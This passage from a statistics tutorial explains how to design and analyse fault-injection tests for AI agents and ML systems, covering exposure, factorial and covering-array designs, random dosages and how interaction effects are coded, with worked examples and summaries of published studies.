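Exposure also varies if the injector gives each tool step the same chance of a fault, as Babu and Agrawal did. If the probability per step is *p* and the steps are independent, a task with *n* steps meets at least one fault with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a fault is injected independently at each step with probability *p* = 0.1, the chance of at least one fault is 27% for a 3-step task and 65% for a 10-step task. The expected number of faults rises from 0.3 to 1. If the longer task loses more performance, the tester can't tell whether it is more fragile or simply had more faults injected.

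A constant probability per step is realistic when real tools fail at a constant rate per call. The tester can instead give every task the same chance, *q*, of at least one fault by setting *p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(1/*n*) for a task with *n* steps. For *q* = 50%, *p* is 0.21 in the 3-step task and 0.07 in the 10-step task. The tester can also fix the position of the fault. Mazumder and Lia specify the tool and the number of the call, and replay the other responses from a recording as long as the agent repeats the recorded calls.

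When hazards are crossed, one can change exposure to another. Suppose slow responses make an agent retry until a 3-step task takes 10 steps. Its chance of meeting a tool error then rises from 27% to 65%, and the tester may find an interaction between slowness and errors even if each error does the same damage as before. That interaction is real for the system as a whole, but the remedy might be to limit retries rather than to improve error handling. By logging exposure in each scenario, the tester can distinguish more frequent errors from more damaging ones.

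### When a fault-injection test supports its conclusion

Even a delivered fault may not create the situation the tester wants to study. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined claims that an agent trusted false information despite evidence against it. The study ran five agent configurations on simulated retail and airline tasks. In one type of fault, the agent asked to change a reservation and the tool reported success without making the change. The agent could discover this by looking up the reservation.

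Of the 1,191 faults, 1,189 took effect, but the agent decided whether and when to look up the reservation. In the main analysis of this fault, the agent acted on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. The evidence against the report never appeared in 57 of those 101 runs, and in another 27 it appeared only after the agent had first used the false information. The agent relied on the false report after seeing evidence against it in only the remaining 17 runs.

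The denominator also changes, because only runs in which the evidence appeared in time can show whether it was ignored. There were 57 such runs out of 141, and the false report was trusted in 17 of them (30%), whereas the overall rate of acting on it was 72%. One configuration acted on the report in all 30 of its runs without having seen the evidence in any of them. Those runs show that it failed to check the report, but not whether it would have ignored the evidence. He and colleagues recommend reporting each claim with the number of runs that could have supported it.

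In a factorial test, a claim about the combined effect of two hazards needs runs that received both. If each hazard independently reached 88% of runs, both would reach about 77%. A table of results should therefore list, for every joint scenario, how many runs received both hazards, only one, or neither.

### Being assigned a fault and receiving one

Dropping the runs that a fault never reached can be misleading. In an invented example, a tester breaks a tool that the agent needs for half of the tasks. The agent answers the other half from memory.

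| Tasks | Success when clean (%) | Success when assigned the fault (%) | Does the fault reach the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered from memory | 95 | 95 | No |
| Need the tool | 70 | 40 | Yes |
| All tasks | 82.5 | 67.5 | In half |

The effect of *assigning* the fault is 67.5 − 82.5 = −15 points, while the effect of *receiving* it, on the tasks where it arrives, is 40 − 70 = −30 points. A tester who drops the runs that the fault never reached from the faulty scenario, but keeps the whole clean baseline, gets 40 − 82.5 = −42.5 points. This measures neither effect, because it compares difficult tasks with a fault to a mixture of easy and difficult tasks without one.

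Dropping the same tasks from the faulted and clean runs solves the problem here, because the task alone determines whether the fault reaches a run. Iannillo and colleagues made a matched comparison of this kind, and removing the runs the fault never reached raised the average loss from 60% to 67%. But they warn against using those runs as a control group, because they were not a random subset. More than half had made no tool call, and the clean runs matched to them scored lower than the other clean runs (7.61 versus 8.15).

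Matching is less reliable when exposure depends on what happens during the run. Suppose slow responses make the agent give up on difficult tasks before it reaches a broken tool. The joint runs that do reach the tool are then mostly on easy tasks, so the broken tool will seem less harmful when responses are slow. Excluding the runs that never reached the tool can therefore create or hide an interaction. Zhou and colleagues excluded 318 runs, only 2% of those scheduled, which limits the possible bias, but excluding a larger share could change the result.

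The safest main analysis compares runs by the condition they were assigned, whether or not the fault reached them, because the tester controlled the assignment. Medical statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis. It measures how breaking a tool affects the system, including runs in which the system manages without it. To estimate the effect of receiving the fault, the tester can divide the effect of assignment by the share of fault-assigned runs that the fault reached. In the example, this gives −15/0.5 = −30. The division is valid only if assignment makes no difference to runs that the fault does not reach, and if no clean runs receive the fault.

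### Order and timing

A table that marks each hazard as absent or present does not record when the hazard began, how long it lasted or which hazard came first. These details matter for agents, robots and other systems that act over time, but hardly matter for the classifier in the main example, because each of its test cases is a single set of readings that already contains all its hazards.

Zhou and colleagues dropped one message at different stages of the same website-administration tasks. When the agents used one particular model and worked in a fixed sequence, they still succeeded in 72.2% of runs after losing an observation from the website, but in none after losing the final handover of evidence. The agents could often read the website again after losing an observation, but they had finished browsing by the final handover. A test plan that recorded only whether a message was lost would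 have treated both losses as the same scenario.

Timing can also affect whether a fault seems dangerous. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that single faults injected at random into a driving system never caused a safety hazard, while 82% of faults aimed at critical situations did. The targeted method also chose the type of fault, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

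When a test injects two faults, their order may determine whether the agent encounters the second. If a search tool first returns an error, the agent may abandon it and never see the corrupted result planned for its next call. If the corrupted result comes first, the agent might use it and then be unable to check it because the tool returns an error. Two faults can start in two orders and three faults in six, and the gaps between them can also vary.

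The tester can fix the timing by a rule, for example that both faults begin at the second tool call, but the results then apply only to that case. Choosing the order at random in each run gives an average over the orders, which may conceal large differences between them. If the order matters, the tester can make it another factor, which adds scenarios. The log should always record when each fault started and stopped, in units that suit the system. *EAST*, for example, delays a robot arm's commands by four calls to the software that generates its actions, rather than by a set time in seconds. Counting calls is less reliable with agents, because an agent may change its plan after the first fault, and its third call may no longer go to the tool that the tester meant to break.

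## How many scenarios does the design need, and which can be left out?

The number of scenarios in a full factorial design is the product of the numbers of levels for each hazard. Three levels of sensor failure, two of noise and four of input shift make 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 scenarios. Each new hazard multiplies that total by its own number of levels. The number of test runs is the total multiplied by the numbers of tasks, repeats and models.

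Suppose a tester wants to run 50 tasks three times in every scenario with each of two models. That makes 300 runs per scenario. If a run costs $0.40 and takes five minutes, and the tester can do 20 runs at once, the budget looks like this:

| Hazards | Levels each | Scenarios | Runs | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2⁵ = 32 | 9,600 | $3,840 | 1.7 days |
| 5 | 3 | 3⁵ = 243 | 72,900 | $29,160 | 13 days |
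| 10 | 2 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 307,200 | $122,880 | 53 days |
| 10 | 3 | 3¹⁰ = 59,049 | 17,714,700 | $7.1 million | 8.4 years |

*Robust Analysis for Resilient AI System* describes an industrial full factorial test with 1,458 scenarios. Beyond that size, most testers have to leave something out. The easiest way to reduce the number of scenarios is to drop the middle levels. With five hazards at three levels each, this cuts 243 scenarios to 32, but the tester can no longer see whether damage grows steadily or jumps at some threshold. The other option is to keep all the levels and run only some of the combinations.

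### Fractional factorial designs

A *fractional factorial design* uses a chosen part of the full set of scenarios, usually a half, a quarter or an eighth. In the invented example, a tester who can run only four of the eight scenarios might choose A, B, C and ABC. Each hazard is then present in two scenarios and absent in two, so the plan looks balanced.

To estimate the effect of shifted inputs (C), the tester compares the average accuracy with and without them:

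(84 + 64)/2 − (85 + 80)/2 = 74 − 82.5 = −8.5.

The main effect of C in the full table is only −1 because shifted inputs subtract 6 points in three of the four comparisons and add 14 in the fourth, where sensors have failed and the readings are noisy.

The estimate is wrong because, in the four scenarios the tester ran, C is present exactly when A and B are both absent (scenario C) or both present (scenario ABC). The comparison that should measure C therefore also measures the interaction between A and B. In the full table, accuracy averages 72 in the four scenarios where A and B are in the same state and 79.5 in the four where they differ, so the interaction is −7.5 in Yates's halved form. (Before halving, it is −25 without shifted inputs and −5 with them, which averages −15.) The tester's estimate is the sum of C's effect and this interaction, −1 − 7.5 = −8.5.

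This mixing of effects is *aliasing*. Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, describe it as linear dependence between the effects in the chosen scenarios, which a full factorial design never has. All three main effects in the example suffer from it:

| Hazard | Estimate from A, B, C and ABC | Main effect in the full table | Aliased interaction |
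|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7.5 | −12.5 | BC: +5 |
| B | −12.5 | −17.5 | AC: +5 |
| C | −8.5 | −1 | AB: −7.5 |

More repeats would not help, because the error does not come from chance. A tester who ran the other four scenarios (clean, AB, AC and BC) would estimate C's effect as +6.5 and might conclude that shifted inputs improve the classifier. In these scenarios, C is present exactly when only one of A and B is, so the tester subtracts the AB interaction instead of adding it, which gives −1 − (−7.5) = +6.5.

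The plan with A, B, C and ABC also never runs AB. The lowest accuracy the tester sees is 64%, and nothing in the results indicates the collapse to 50%.

### Resolution

Statisticians grade fractional designs by *resolution*, usually written as a Roman numeral. A design's resolution is the smallest total number of hazards in any two effects that are aliased with each other. In the example, C (one hazard) is aliased with AB (two hazards), so the resolution is III.

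With ten hazards at two levels, the standard fractional designs offer these choices:

| Scenarios | Resolution | Effects that the design mixes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | III | Main effects with interactions of two hazards |
| 32 | IV | Main effects with interactions of three; interactions of two with one another |
| 128 | V | Main effects with interactions of four; interactions of two with interactions of three |
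| 1,024 | Full factorial | None |

Testers can use a resolution III design to find which of many hazards matter, provided that interactions are small. To measure how pairs of hazards interact, they need resolution V, which takes 128 of the 1,024 scenarios for ten hazards and 16 of the 32 for five. Those 16 scenarios give 16 averages, exactly enough to estimate the overall mean, five main effects and ten interactions between pairs.

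These savings depend on assumptions about the scenarios that nobody ran. Ten hazards have 1,023 main effects and interactions, and 968 of them involve three or more hazards. The tester assumes that only a few effects are large, mostly main effects and interactions between pairs. If all interactions of three or more hazards are zero, a resolution V design estimates everything else without bias. Shyamal and colleagues note that experimenters commonly make this assumption when they know little about the system in advance.

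The invented classifier violates it, because the interaction of A and B is larger than the main effect of C and changes by 20 points when C is present. A resolution V design with three hazards would need all eight scenarios anyway. In a larger test, a three-hazard interaction this strong would distort the estimated interaction of some pair of hazards.

Systems with backups are the most likely to break the assumption. Shyamal and colleagues give an example from genetics, in which one gene can compensate for the loss of its near-duplicate, so disabling both does far more damage than you would expect from disabling each one alone. Robot software can behave the same way. *RoboDx* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing and repairing such software, includes 12 programs with two faults each. In 7 of the 12, neither fault alone makes the robot fail a hidden test. A program generator built these pairs,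 so they don't show how common such pairs are in practice.

They do show the danger of a popular shortcut, which is to test each hazard alone, discard the harmless ones and test the rest in every combination. In those seven programs, the tester would discard both faults and never run the combination that fails. A fractional design is less likely to miss such a pair. If two faults cause a loss of 20 points together and none separately, each has a main effect of −10, because the other is present in half of the scenarios. The tester would notice that both faults matter, although aliasing might hide that the loss comes from their interaction.

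### Covering arrays

A tester who mainly wants to find failures, rather than measure effects, can use far fewer scenarios with a *covering array*. In a covering array of strength *t*, every combination of levels of any *t* factors appears in at least one scenario. For two-level hazards and *t* = 2, each pair of hazards must appear with both absent, with only the first present, with only the second present, and with both present.

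In the invented example, the four scenarios clean, AB, AC and BC meet this condition. They also include the collapse, since AB is one of them. With more hazards the savings become dramatic. Six scenarios cover all pairs of ten two-level hazards, which here have numbers from 1 to 10:

| Scenario | Hazards present |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
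| 5 | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

Scenario 1 has no hazards, so it covers the case where both hazards of a pair are absent. Each hazard is present in three of the other five scenarios, and no two hazards have the same three. Any two sets of three scenarios out of five share at least one, so every pair of hazards occurs together at least once. Because the sets differ, each hazard in a pair also occurs at least once without the other. There are only ten ways to choose three scenarios from five, so an eleventh hazard would need a seventh scenario. Covering every combination of three hazards takes 12 scenarios, compared with 1,024 for the full factorial design.

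Six results aren't enough to separate ten main effects, let alone the interactions. If the system fails in scenario 2, the cause might be any of six hazards, any of their 15 pairs or some larger combination. The tester can narrow this down by removing one hazard at a time from the failing scenario. If a single pair causes the failure, removing either hazard in that pair will stop it.

A tester can also cover a pair of hazards and still miss the damage they do together. The scenarios A, B, C and ABC also form a covering array of strength 2, but they combine failed sensors with noise only in ABC, where shifted inputs raise accuracy to 64%. If the tester counted anything below 60% as a failure, all four scenarios would pass. The collapse requires failed sensors, noise and the *absence* of shifted inputs. Only an array of strength 3 is certain to contain that combination of three settings, and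 with three hazards that array is the full factorial design.

The guarantee is therefore strongest for faults that appear whenever a certain combination is present, whatever the other settings are. Software testers often work with faults like this. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) uses a collection of real faults from the Linux kernel and two other programs. Each fault corresponds to certain combinations of values, and any test that covers one of them can detect it. For a machine-learning system, the tester has to choose a threshold for failure and repeat each scenario often enough to tell a real drop from an unlucky run.

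### Combinatorial testing of machine-learning models

Researchers have adapted coverage to training data. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model makes more mistakes on images with combinations of features that were absent from its training data. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits, then tested it on 10,000 images at each of several rotation angles.

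They described each image by four features: the digit, whether its shape is closed like a 0 or an 8, how dark the image is, and where the image falls on a map that a second neural network learned from the upright images. Four features make six pairs, and they called an image "covered" if all six of its pairs of feature values occurred in the training data, and "not covered" otherwise.

| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images (%) | Accuracy on images not covered (%) | Share of images not covered (%) |
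|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96 | 81 | 1.6 |
| 30° | 76 | 51 | 3.8 |
| 45° | 49 | 18 | 16.8 |
| 90° | 21 | 9 | 31.5 |

At every angle, the network did worse on images with an unfamiliar pair, which is evidence that missing combinations can help a tester find difficult cases. Position on the map alone worked less well. Cody and colleagues also tried counting every image as "not covered" if its region of the map contained an uncovered image. The gap at 30° then shrank from 25 points to 11, and the gap at 75° reversed.

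However, most of the errors were on covered images. At 30° the network misclassified about 2,300 covered images and fewer than 200 uncovered ones, and at 90° covered images still accounted for about two-thirds of its errors. A tester who searched only for missing pairs would have overlooked most of the errors caused by rotation, because the network had never seen a rotated digit and none of the four features recorded the angle directly.

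The result also depends on which features the tester chooses. Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error in early experiments that left out the position on the map, because rotation hardly changes the other features. Similarly, an array that covers every pair of hazards on the tester's list doesn't test for a cause that is missing from the list. However, Cody and colleagues measured gaps in training data and did not inject faults, so their results can't show how many failures a covering array of hazards would find.

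### Choosing scenarios in stages

The tester doesn't have to choose every scenario in advance. After running A, B, C and ABC, a tester who doubts the estimate of −8.5 for shifted inputs can run the other four, which give an estimate of +6.5. The average of the two estimates is −1, which is the main effect of C, and half the difference between them is −7.5, which is the interaction of A and B. If the first four scenarios had shown only negligible losses, the tester might have stopped there and left out the other four.

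If testers run the scenarios in stages, the system may change between batches. For example, the provider of a hosted model may update it, and testers could mistake the effect of the update for an effect of whatever else differs between the batches. Testers can check for this by repeating one or two of the early scenarios in the later batch.

A tester can also use a model of the system to choose which faults to run. DriveFI, the tool in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, is an early example for automated driving. Its developers listed 98,400 possible faults in simulated driving scenes. At nine minutes each, running all of them would have taken 615 days.

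For each moment of a drive, DriveFI instead calculates a safety margin, which is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how they influence one another, to model how sensor readings, the car's picture of its surroundings and its driving commands affect the car's motion. For each candidate fault, the tool sets the corrupted variable to its false value in the network, predicts the car's motion at the next time step and recalculates the margin. It selects faults that would turn a positive margin zero or negative.

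One selected fault raised the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6 just after another vehicle changed lanes and cut the margin from 20 metres to 2. The same fault would probably have been harmless at most other moments, because the car had a larger margin and recalculated its commands many times a second.

The tool selected 561 faults in less than four hours. The 82% that proved hazardous came from only 68 of 7,200 scenes, which helps to explain why random injection had found no hazardous faults. Running the selected faults at nine minutes each would take another three and a half days.

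That success rate doesn't measure how many dangerous faults the network missed, and a search like this is likely to miss whatever its model leaves out. The method also considers one fault at a time. A tester could extend it to pairs only if the model represented how the two faults affect each other, which is often what the test is meant to discover. Because the tool searches for bad outcomes, the average loss over the cases it selects is much larger than the average loss in use.

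### Drawing combinations at random

A simpler way to explore many hazards is to decide randomly and independently whether each hazard is present in each run. Shyamal and colleagues analysed this approach, which they call probabilistic factorial design. They took the idea from cell biology, where researchers apply many genetic changes to a plate of cells and each cell takes up a random combination. The experimenter controls only the *dosage* of each treatment, which is the probability that a cell receives it. In a fault-injection test, the dosage would be the probability that a hazard is present in a run.

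Their model writes the outcome as a sum of effects plus random noise:

*y* = Σ β_S ∏ x_i + ε.

Each *x* is +1 if its hazard is present and −1 if it is absent. The sum runs over every set *S* of hazards, and the product multiplies the *x* values for the hazards in *S*. A set with one hazard gives a main effect, and a set with two gives an interaction. In the invented example, the coefficient β for shifted inputs is −0.5, half the main effect, because *x* changes by 2 when the hazard appears. The key assumption is that β is zero for every set of more than *k* hazards.

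Shyamal and colleagues proved that a dosage of one half for every hazard is nearly the best choice for any *k*. With *n* runs, the expected total squared error of the estimated coefficients is within a factor of 1 + O(ln(*n*)/*n*) of the lowest that any fixed dosages could achieve, and this factor approaches 1 as *n* grows.

When each hazard is present in half the runs, its presence gives no information about the others, so on average all the effects are uncorrelated. If noise were present in 90% of runs instead, the tester would have few noise-free runs for comparison. The effect of noise would also be harder to separate from those of its interactions, because "failed sensors" and "failed sensors with noise" would be almost the same condition.

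Suppose a tester makes 1,000 runs with ten hazards at a dosage of one half. Each of the 1,024 possible combinations occurs about once on average, and about 38% never occur. But any given pair of hazards is present together in about 250 runs, so the tester has plenty of data on pairs. If the tester leaves a strong three-hazard interaction out of the model, it acts mostly as additional noise. In a fractional design, that interaction could never be separated from some other effect, just as AB cannot be separated from C.

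The number of runs sufficient for an accurate estimate grows no faster than *k p*³ᵏ ln(*p*), where *p* is the number of hazards and *k* is the largest number of hazards that interact. If at most two hazards interact, going from 10 hazards to 20 multiplies this bound by about 83, while the full factorial design becomes 1,024 times as large. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so testers can't use it to calculate how many runs they need.

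Random combinations are convenient when software injects the faults, since switching scenarios then takes almost no effort. The tester should also assign tasks at random or in balanced groups, so that difficult tasks don't coincide with one hazard. The main drawback is that, with ten hazards under test, a typical run contains five. If the system nearly always fails under five hazards, most runs will give no information about the effect of each. A lower dosage would keep the system working and resemble real operation more closely, but pairs of hazards would become rare. If each hazard appears in 10% of runs, two given hazards coincide in only 1%.

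Shyamal and colleagues also propose a way to choose new dosages after each round of results. A tester could use it to focus later runs on hazards whose effects are still uncertain.

### Partial crossing with five faults

Many published tests run only some of the possible combinations of their faults, without following any of these standard designs. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) studies whether the agents in a team can identify which part of their own system caused a failure. One of its test systems has three language-model agents, acting as a doctor, a chief of rehabilitation and a physiotherapist, that plan robot-assisted walking therapy for children with cerebral palsy. The researchers injected one fault into each agent, one into a sensor and one into the behaviour of a patient's parent. These five faults, each absent or present, make 32 possible scenarios,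 and the test includes 15 of them.

| Faults present | Possible scenarios | Scenarios in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The missing pair is the chief of rehabilitation and the parent, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give no reason for leaving it out. Overlap between the two faults doesn't explain the omission on its own. The faulty chief schedules too many therapy sessions and the parent presses for more than the protocol allows, but the faulty physiotherapist also recommends too many, and the test pairs that fault with each of the other two.

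The results for the other pairs suggest that a tester could not have calculated the result for the missing pair, the chief and the parent. In one version of the method, each agent reviews its own part in the session and then votes on the cause. With the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, this version identified the cause in 43 of 50 trials with one fault, 48 of 90 with two and 4 of 10 with all five. The agents identified the chief's fault and the physiotherapist's fault in all ten trials when each occurred alone, but in none when both occurred together. They also identified the sensor's and the parent's faults in all ten trials when each occurred alone, and succeeded in nine when both occurred together. Perfect results for the chief and the parent alone are therefore consistent with any result from zero to ten for the missing pair.

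These scores measure how well the agents diagnose faults, not how much the faults harm the therapy plans, so they can't show whether the faults make one another worse for a patient.

The design also lacks a clean scenario, so the tester can't calculate any interaction between two faults or measure how often the agents blame a component when nothing is wrong. Adding the clean scenario and the missing pair would bring the total to 17 and let the tester calculate all ten pairwise interactions.

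A resolution V design would need 16 scenarios for the same five faults, for example the five single faults, the ten combinations of three and the one with all five. Each interaction estimate would use all 16 scenarios instead of four, so its variance would be about a quarter as large for the same total number of runs. However, the tester would have to assume that interactions of three faults are negligible, and most of the runs would have three faults at once. For a method that found both faults in only about half of the trials with two, scores with three might be too close to zero to be useful. Testing single faults and pairs is then more informative, even though the estimates are less precise.

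## How is an interaction effect calculated and read?

A full factorial test of the three hazards gives eight accuracies. The tester can calculate seven effects from these: a main effect for each hazard, an interaction for each pair and one three-way interaction. Two common methods give different numbers for the same results. The interaction of failed sensors and noise is −7.5 points with one method and −25 with the other.

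### Averages with plus and minus signs

The first method treats every effect as a *contrast*. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a factorial study of changes to small language models, defines a contrast as a difference between two group averages. The tester codes each hazard as +1 when present and −1 when absent, then multiplies the codes of the hazards involved to get the sign for their interaction. In scenario A, for example, A is coded +1 and B is coded −1, so the sign for AB is minus.

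| Scenario | Accuracy (%) | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |
| A | 85 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| B | 80 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| C | 84 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| AB | 50 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| AC | 79 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| BC | 74 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| ABC | 64 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
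| **Effect** | | −12.5 | −17.5 | −1 | −7.5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |

Each effect is the average accuracy of the four scenarios with a plus in its column, minus the average of the four with a minus. For failed sensors, this gives

(85 + 50 + 79 + 64)/4 − (90 + 80 + 84 + 74)/4 = 69.5 − 82 = −12.5.

For the interaction of failed sensors and noise, it gives

(90 + 84 + 50 + 64)/4 − (85 + 80 + 79 + 74)/4 = 72 − 79.5 = −7.5.

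Every column uses all eight results, sorted into different groups. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* describes this as recycling the subjects of an experiment.

The second calculation compares scenarios where A and B are in the same state with scenarios where they differ. This comparison measures how much noise changes the effect of failed sensors. On average, that effect is −20 with noise and −5 without it. The difference is −15, and half of that is −7.5.

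Halving makes the numbers easy to combine. When noise is present, the effect of failed sensors is the main effect plus the interaction, −12.5 − 7.5 = −20. Without noise, it is the main effect minus the interaction, −12.5 + 7.5 = −5.

### Differences from the clean baseline

In the second method, the tester codes each hazard as 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, and measures everything from the clean scenario. The eight results then fit the formula

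accuracy = 90 − 5A − 10B − 6C − 25AB + 0AC + 0BC + 20ABC.

For scenario AB, the tester sets A and B to 1 and C to 0, which gives 90 − 5 − 10 − 25 = 50. The number in front of each pair is the shortfall from the additive prediction when only those two hazards are present. The last number comes from all eight results:

64 − 50 − 79 − 74 + 85 + 80 + 84 − 90 = +20.

| Effect | Averaged, −1/+1 codes | From the clean baseline, 0/1 codes |
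|---|---|---|
| A | −12.5 | −5 |
| B | −17.5 | −10 |
| C | −1 | −6 |
| AB | −7.5 | −25 |
| AC | +5 | 0 |
| BC | +5 | 0 |
| ABC | +5 | +20 |

The two methods give different numbers for two reasons. First, the baseline method measures each pair's interaction only when the third hazard is absent, while the −1/+1 method averages it over both states of the third hazard. Failed sensors and shifted inputs do not interact without noise, but with noise their interaction is +20 (64 − 50 − 74 + 80), so the average is +10. Second, the −1/+1 method halves that average to +5 and divides the three-way interaction by four, which turns +20 into +5.

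Biologists use the same two conventions to measure how mutations change each other's effects. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, call the baseline version local, because it measures effects relative to one reference organism, and the averaged version global. They show that each can be converted into the other without losing information. As with main effects, the better choice for a machine-learning system depends on where it will operate.

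The interaction coefficient also depends on the numbers used to code the factor levels. *is the power to test an interaction effect less* (2019) compares codes of −0.5 and +0.5 with codes of −1 and +1. In a regression on the invented results, the first pair gives an AB coefficient of −15 and the second gives −3.75. The same interaction can therefore be reported as −25, −15, −7.5 or −3.75.

According to CADIO's *What is gained by using effect coding rather than dummy coding*, a guide for researchers who design behavioural interventions, two definitions of an interaction are in wide use and researchers rarely distinguish them. Lecture notes from Purdue University contain both. They define the interaction in words as the difference between two average changes, but the formula that follows gives half that difference.

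The programming language R can add to the confusion because it uses codes of 0 and 1 by default, as *Unbalanced 2 x 2 Factorial Designs and the Interaction Effect* notes. If a tester fits the full model to the classifier's results in R, the coefficient for failed sensors is −5, which is the effect on a clean system. A tester who labelled it the "main effect" would be wrong by 7.5 points. To avoid this mistake, *Successful Prediction Is Associated With Enhanced Encoding*, a report of memory experiments, fitted one model without interactions to estimate average effects and another with interactions to study differences between conditions.

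Changing the codes doesn't make an interaction easier to detect. In a test of two hazards, the model with the interaction makes the same predictions under either set of codes, and so does the model without it. The significance test is therefore also the same, as *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) explains. With three hazards, this is still true of the three-way interaction, but the test for AB depends on the codes. One set tests the AB interaction when inputs are not shifted, and the other tests its average across shifted and unshifted inputs.

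A report should state which codes it uses for the factor levels and whether it halves the interactions. It should also print the result for every scenario, so that readers can calculate whichever version of the interaction they need. Some studies need more than one version. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one interaction measure close to zero and another that is statistically significant, and explains that the two measure different things and do not conflict.

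### Three-way interactions

The interaction between failed sensors and noise is −25 on normal inputs and −5 on shifted ones, so the three-way interaction is −5 − (−25) = +20. The plus sign means that accuracy with all three hazards is 20 points above the prediction from the single hazards and the pairs. It is still 26 points below the clean baseline.

The result is +20 whichever pair the tester starts from. For example, failed sensors and shifted inputs have an interaction of 0 without noise and +20 with it. The tester therefore can't tell from the arithmetic which hazard is changing the effect of the others. If shifted inputs (C) trigger a safeguard, that would explain the result, but the tester would have to learn this from the system's logs or design.

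Pairs with no interaction do not rule out a three-way interaction. AC and BC are both zero when measured from the clean baseline, so a tester who checked only pairs might assume that shifted inputs never interact with anything.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, reports a three-way interaction in a full factorial test of five components of a language-model agent: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on its own work. The outcome was F₁, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the words of an answer match the correct one, on questions that require several facts. With tools switched on, adding structured reasoning lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, and adding reflection lowered it to 0.212. With both, the score was 0.271. The interaction of reasoning and reflection was therefore

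0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284 = +0.126.

Liu reports a three-way interaction of +0.175, using the agent with no components as the baseline. This implies that reasoning and reflection had an interaction of about −0.05 without tools. These figures come from one random seed, and Liu treats the three-way interaction as exploratory. With tools, the interaction between reasoning and reflection falls from +0.126 on one seed to +0.045 when averaged over ten.

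### Simple effects before main effects

Ranking the hazards by main effect could lead a tester to overlook shifted inputs (C), which would come last with a main effect of −1 point. The four simple effects of C show why it still deserves attention.

| Other hazards present | Accuracy without C (%) | Accuracy with C (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | −6 |
| A | 85 | 79 | −6 |
| B | 80 | 74 | −6 |
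| A and B | 50 | 64 | +14 |

The average of −1 is correct, but it is not close to any of the four changes.

Testers should read simple effects before main effects. It helps to start with the three-way interaction. If it is too large to ignore, they should look at each pair of hazards twice, once with the third hazard absent and once with it present. If a pair interacts strongly, they should then look at each hazard's effect at every setting of the other.

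CADIO disputes the stronger claim that main effects are impossible to interpret whenever interactions are large. With −1/+1 codes and the same number of runs in every scenario, the estimates are uncorrelated, so an interaction doesn't distort the estimate of a main effect. A tester still has to decide whether that average effect is useful.

The average also depends on how much weight each setting gets. Liu summarises each agent component by its Shapley value, which is its average effect over every order in which the components could be added. The three hazards can arrive in six orders. Shifted inputs come first in two of them (−6 each time), last in two (+14), and second in the other two (−6). The average is

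(−6 − 6 + 14 + 14 − 6 − 6)/6 = +0.7.

Shifted inputs slightly improve the classifier by this measure but slightly harm it by the usual main effect. Neither average shows that the effect of shifted inputs changes direction between conditions.

A near-zero average can hide a reversal in published experiments too. *EO-Agents* (Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2026) crossed two language models in three roles: filtering pairs of satellite datasets, writing research hypotheses about them, and judging the hypotheses. The choice of judge explained 25.1% of the variance in scores for importance, while the choice of filter and writer together explained 0.34%. These figures cover each role separately. If each judge had favoured hypotheses written by its own model, the two preferences could have cancelled and left the writer with a share near zero. However, the paper reports that one judge scored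 about 0.6 points higher than the other in nearly every combination, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

### Interaction plots

An interaction plot makes interactions easier to see. The vertical axis shows the outcome, the horizontal axis shows the levels of one hazard, and each line represents one level of a second hazard. Parallel lines mean that the first hazard has the same effect at every level of the second, so there is no interaction.

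For the classifier, the horizontal axis could run from working sensors to failed sensors. On normal inputs, the line without noise falls from 90 to 85 and the line with noise falls from 80 to 50, so the lines spread apart. On shifted inputs, they fall from 84 to 79 and from 74 to 64, so they are much closer to parallel. The tester should draw these as two panels. In a single plot averaged over the inputs, the lines would fall from 87 to 82 and from 77 to 57, which matches neither panel. NIST's *Interaction effects matrix plot* has the same limitation. It describes a grid that helps experimenters rank many factors at once, but the grid shows only main effects and pairs of factors, so a three-way interaction can't appear in it.

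*Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) provides data for a realistic plot. In the study, language models chose which part of a software system should handle each request. The model either wrote its decision in JSON, a structured text format, or gave a short code that other software expanded.

| Model family | Routing accuracy with JSON (%) | Routing accuracy with short code (%) | Change |
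|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 86.1 | 63.0 | −23.2 |
| OpenAI | 85.7 | 58.5 | −27.2 |
| Llama | 82.3 | 22.8 | −59.5 |

On a plot, the lines for the three model families would start close together, and then Llama's would drop steeply. The average change of −36.6 points overstates the damage for the other two families and greatly understates it for Llama.

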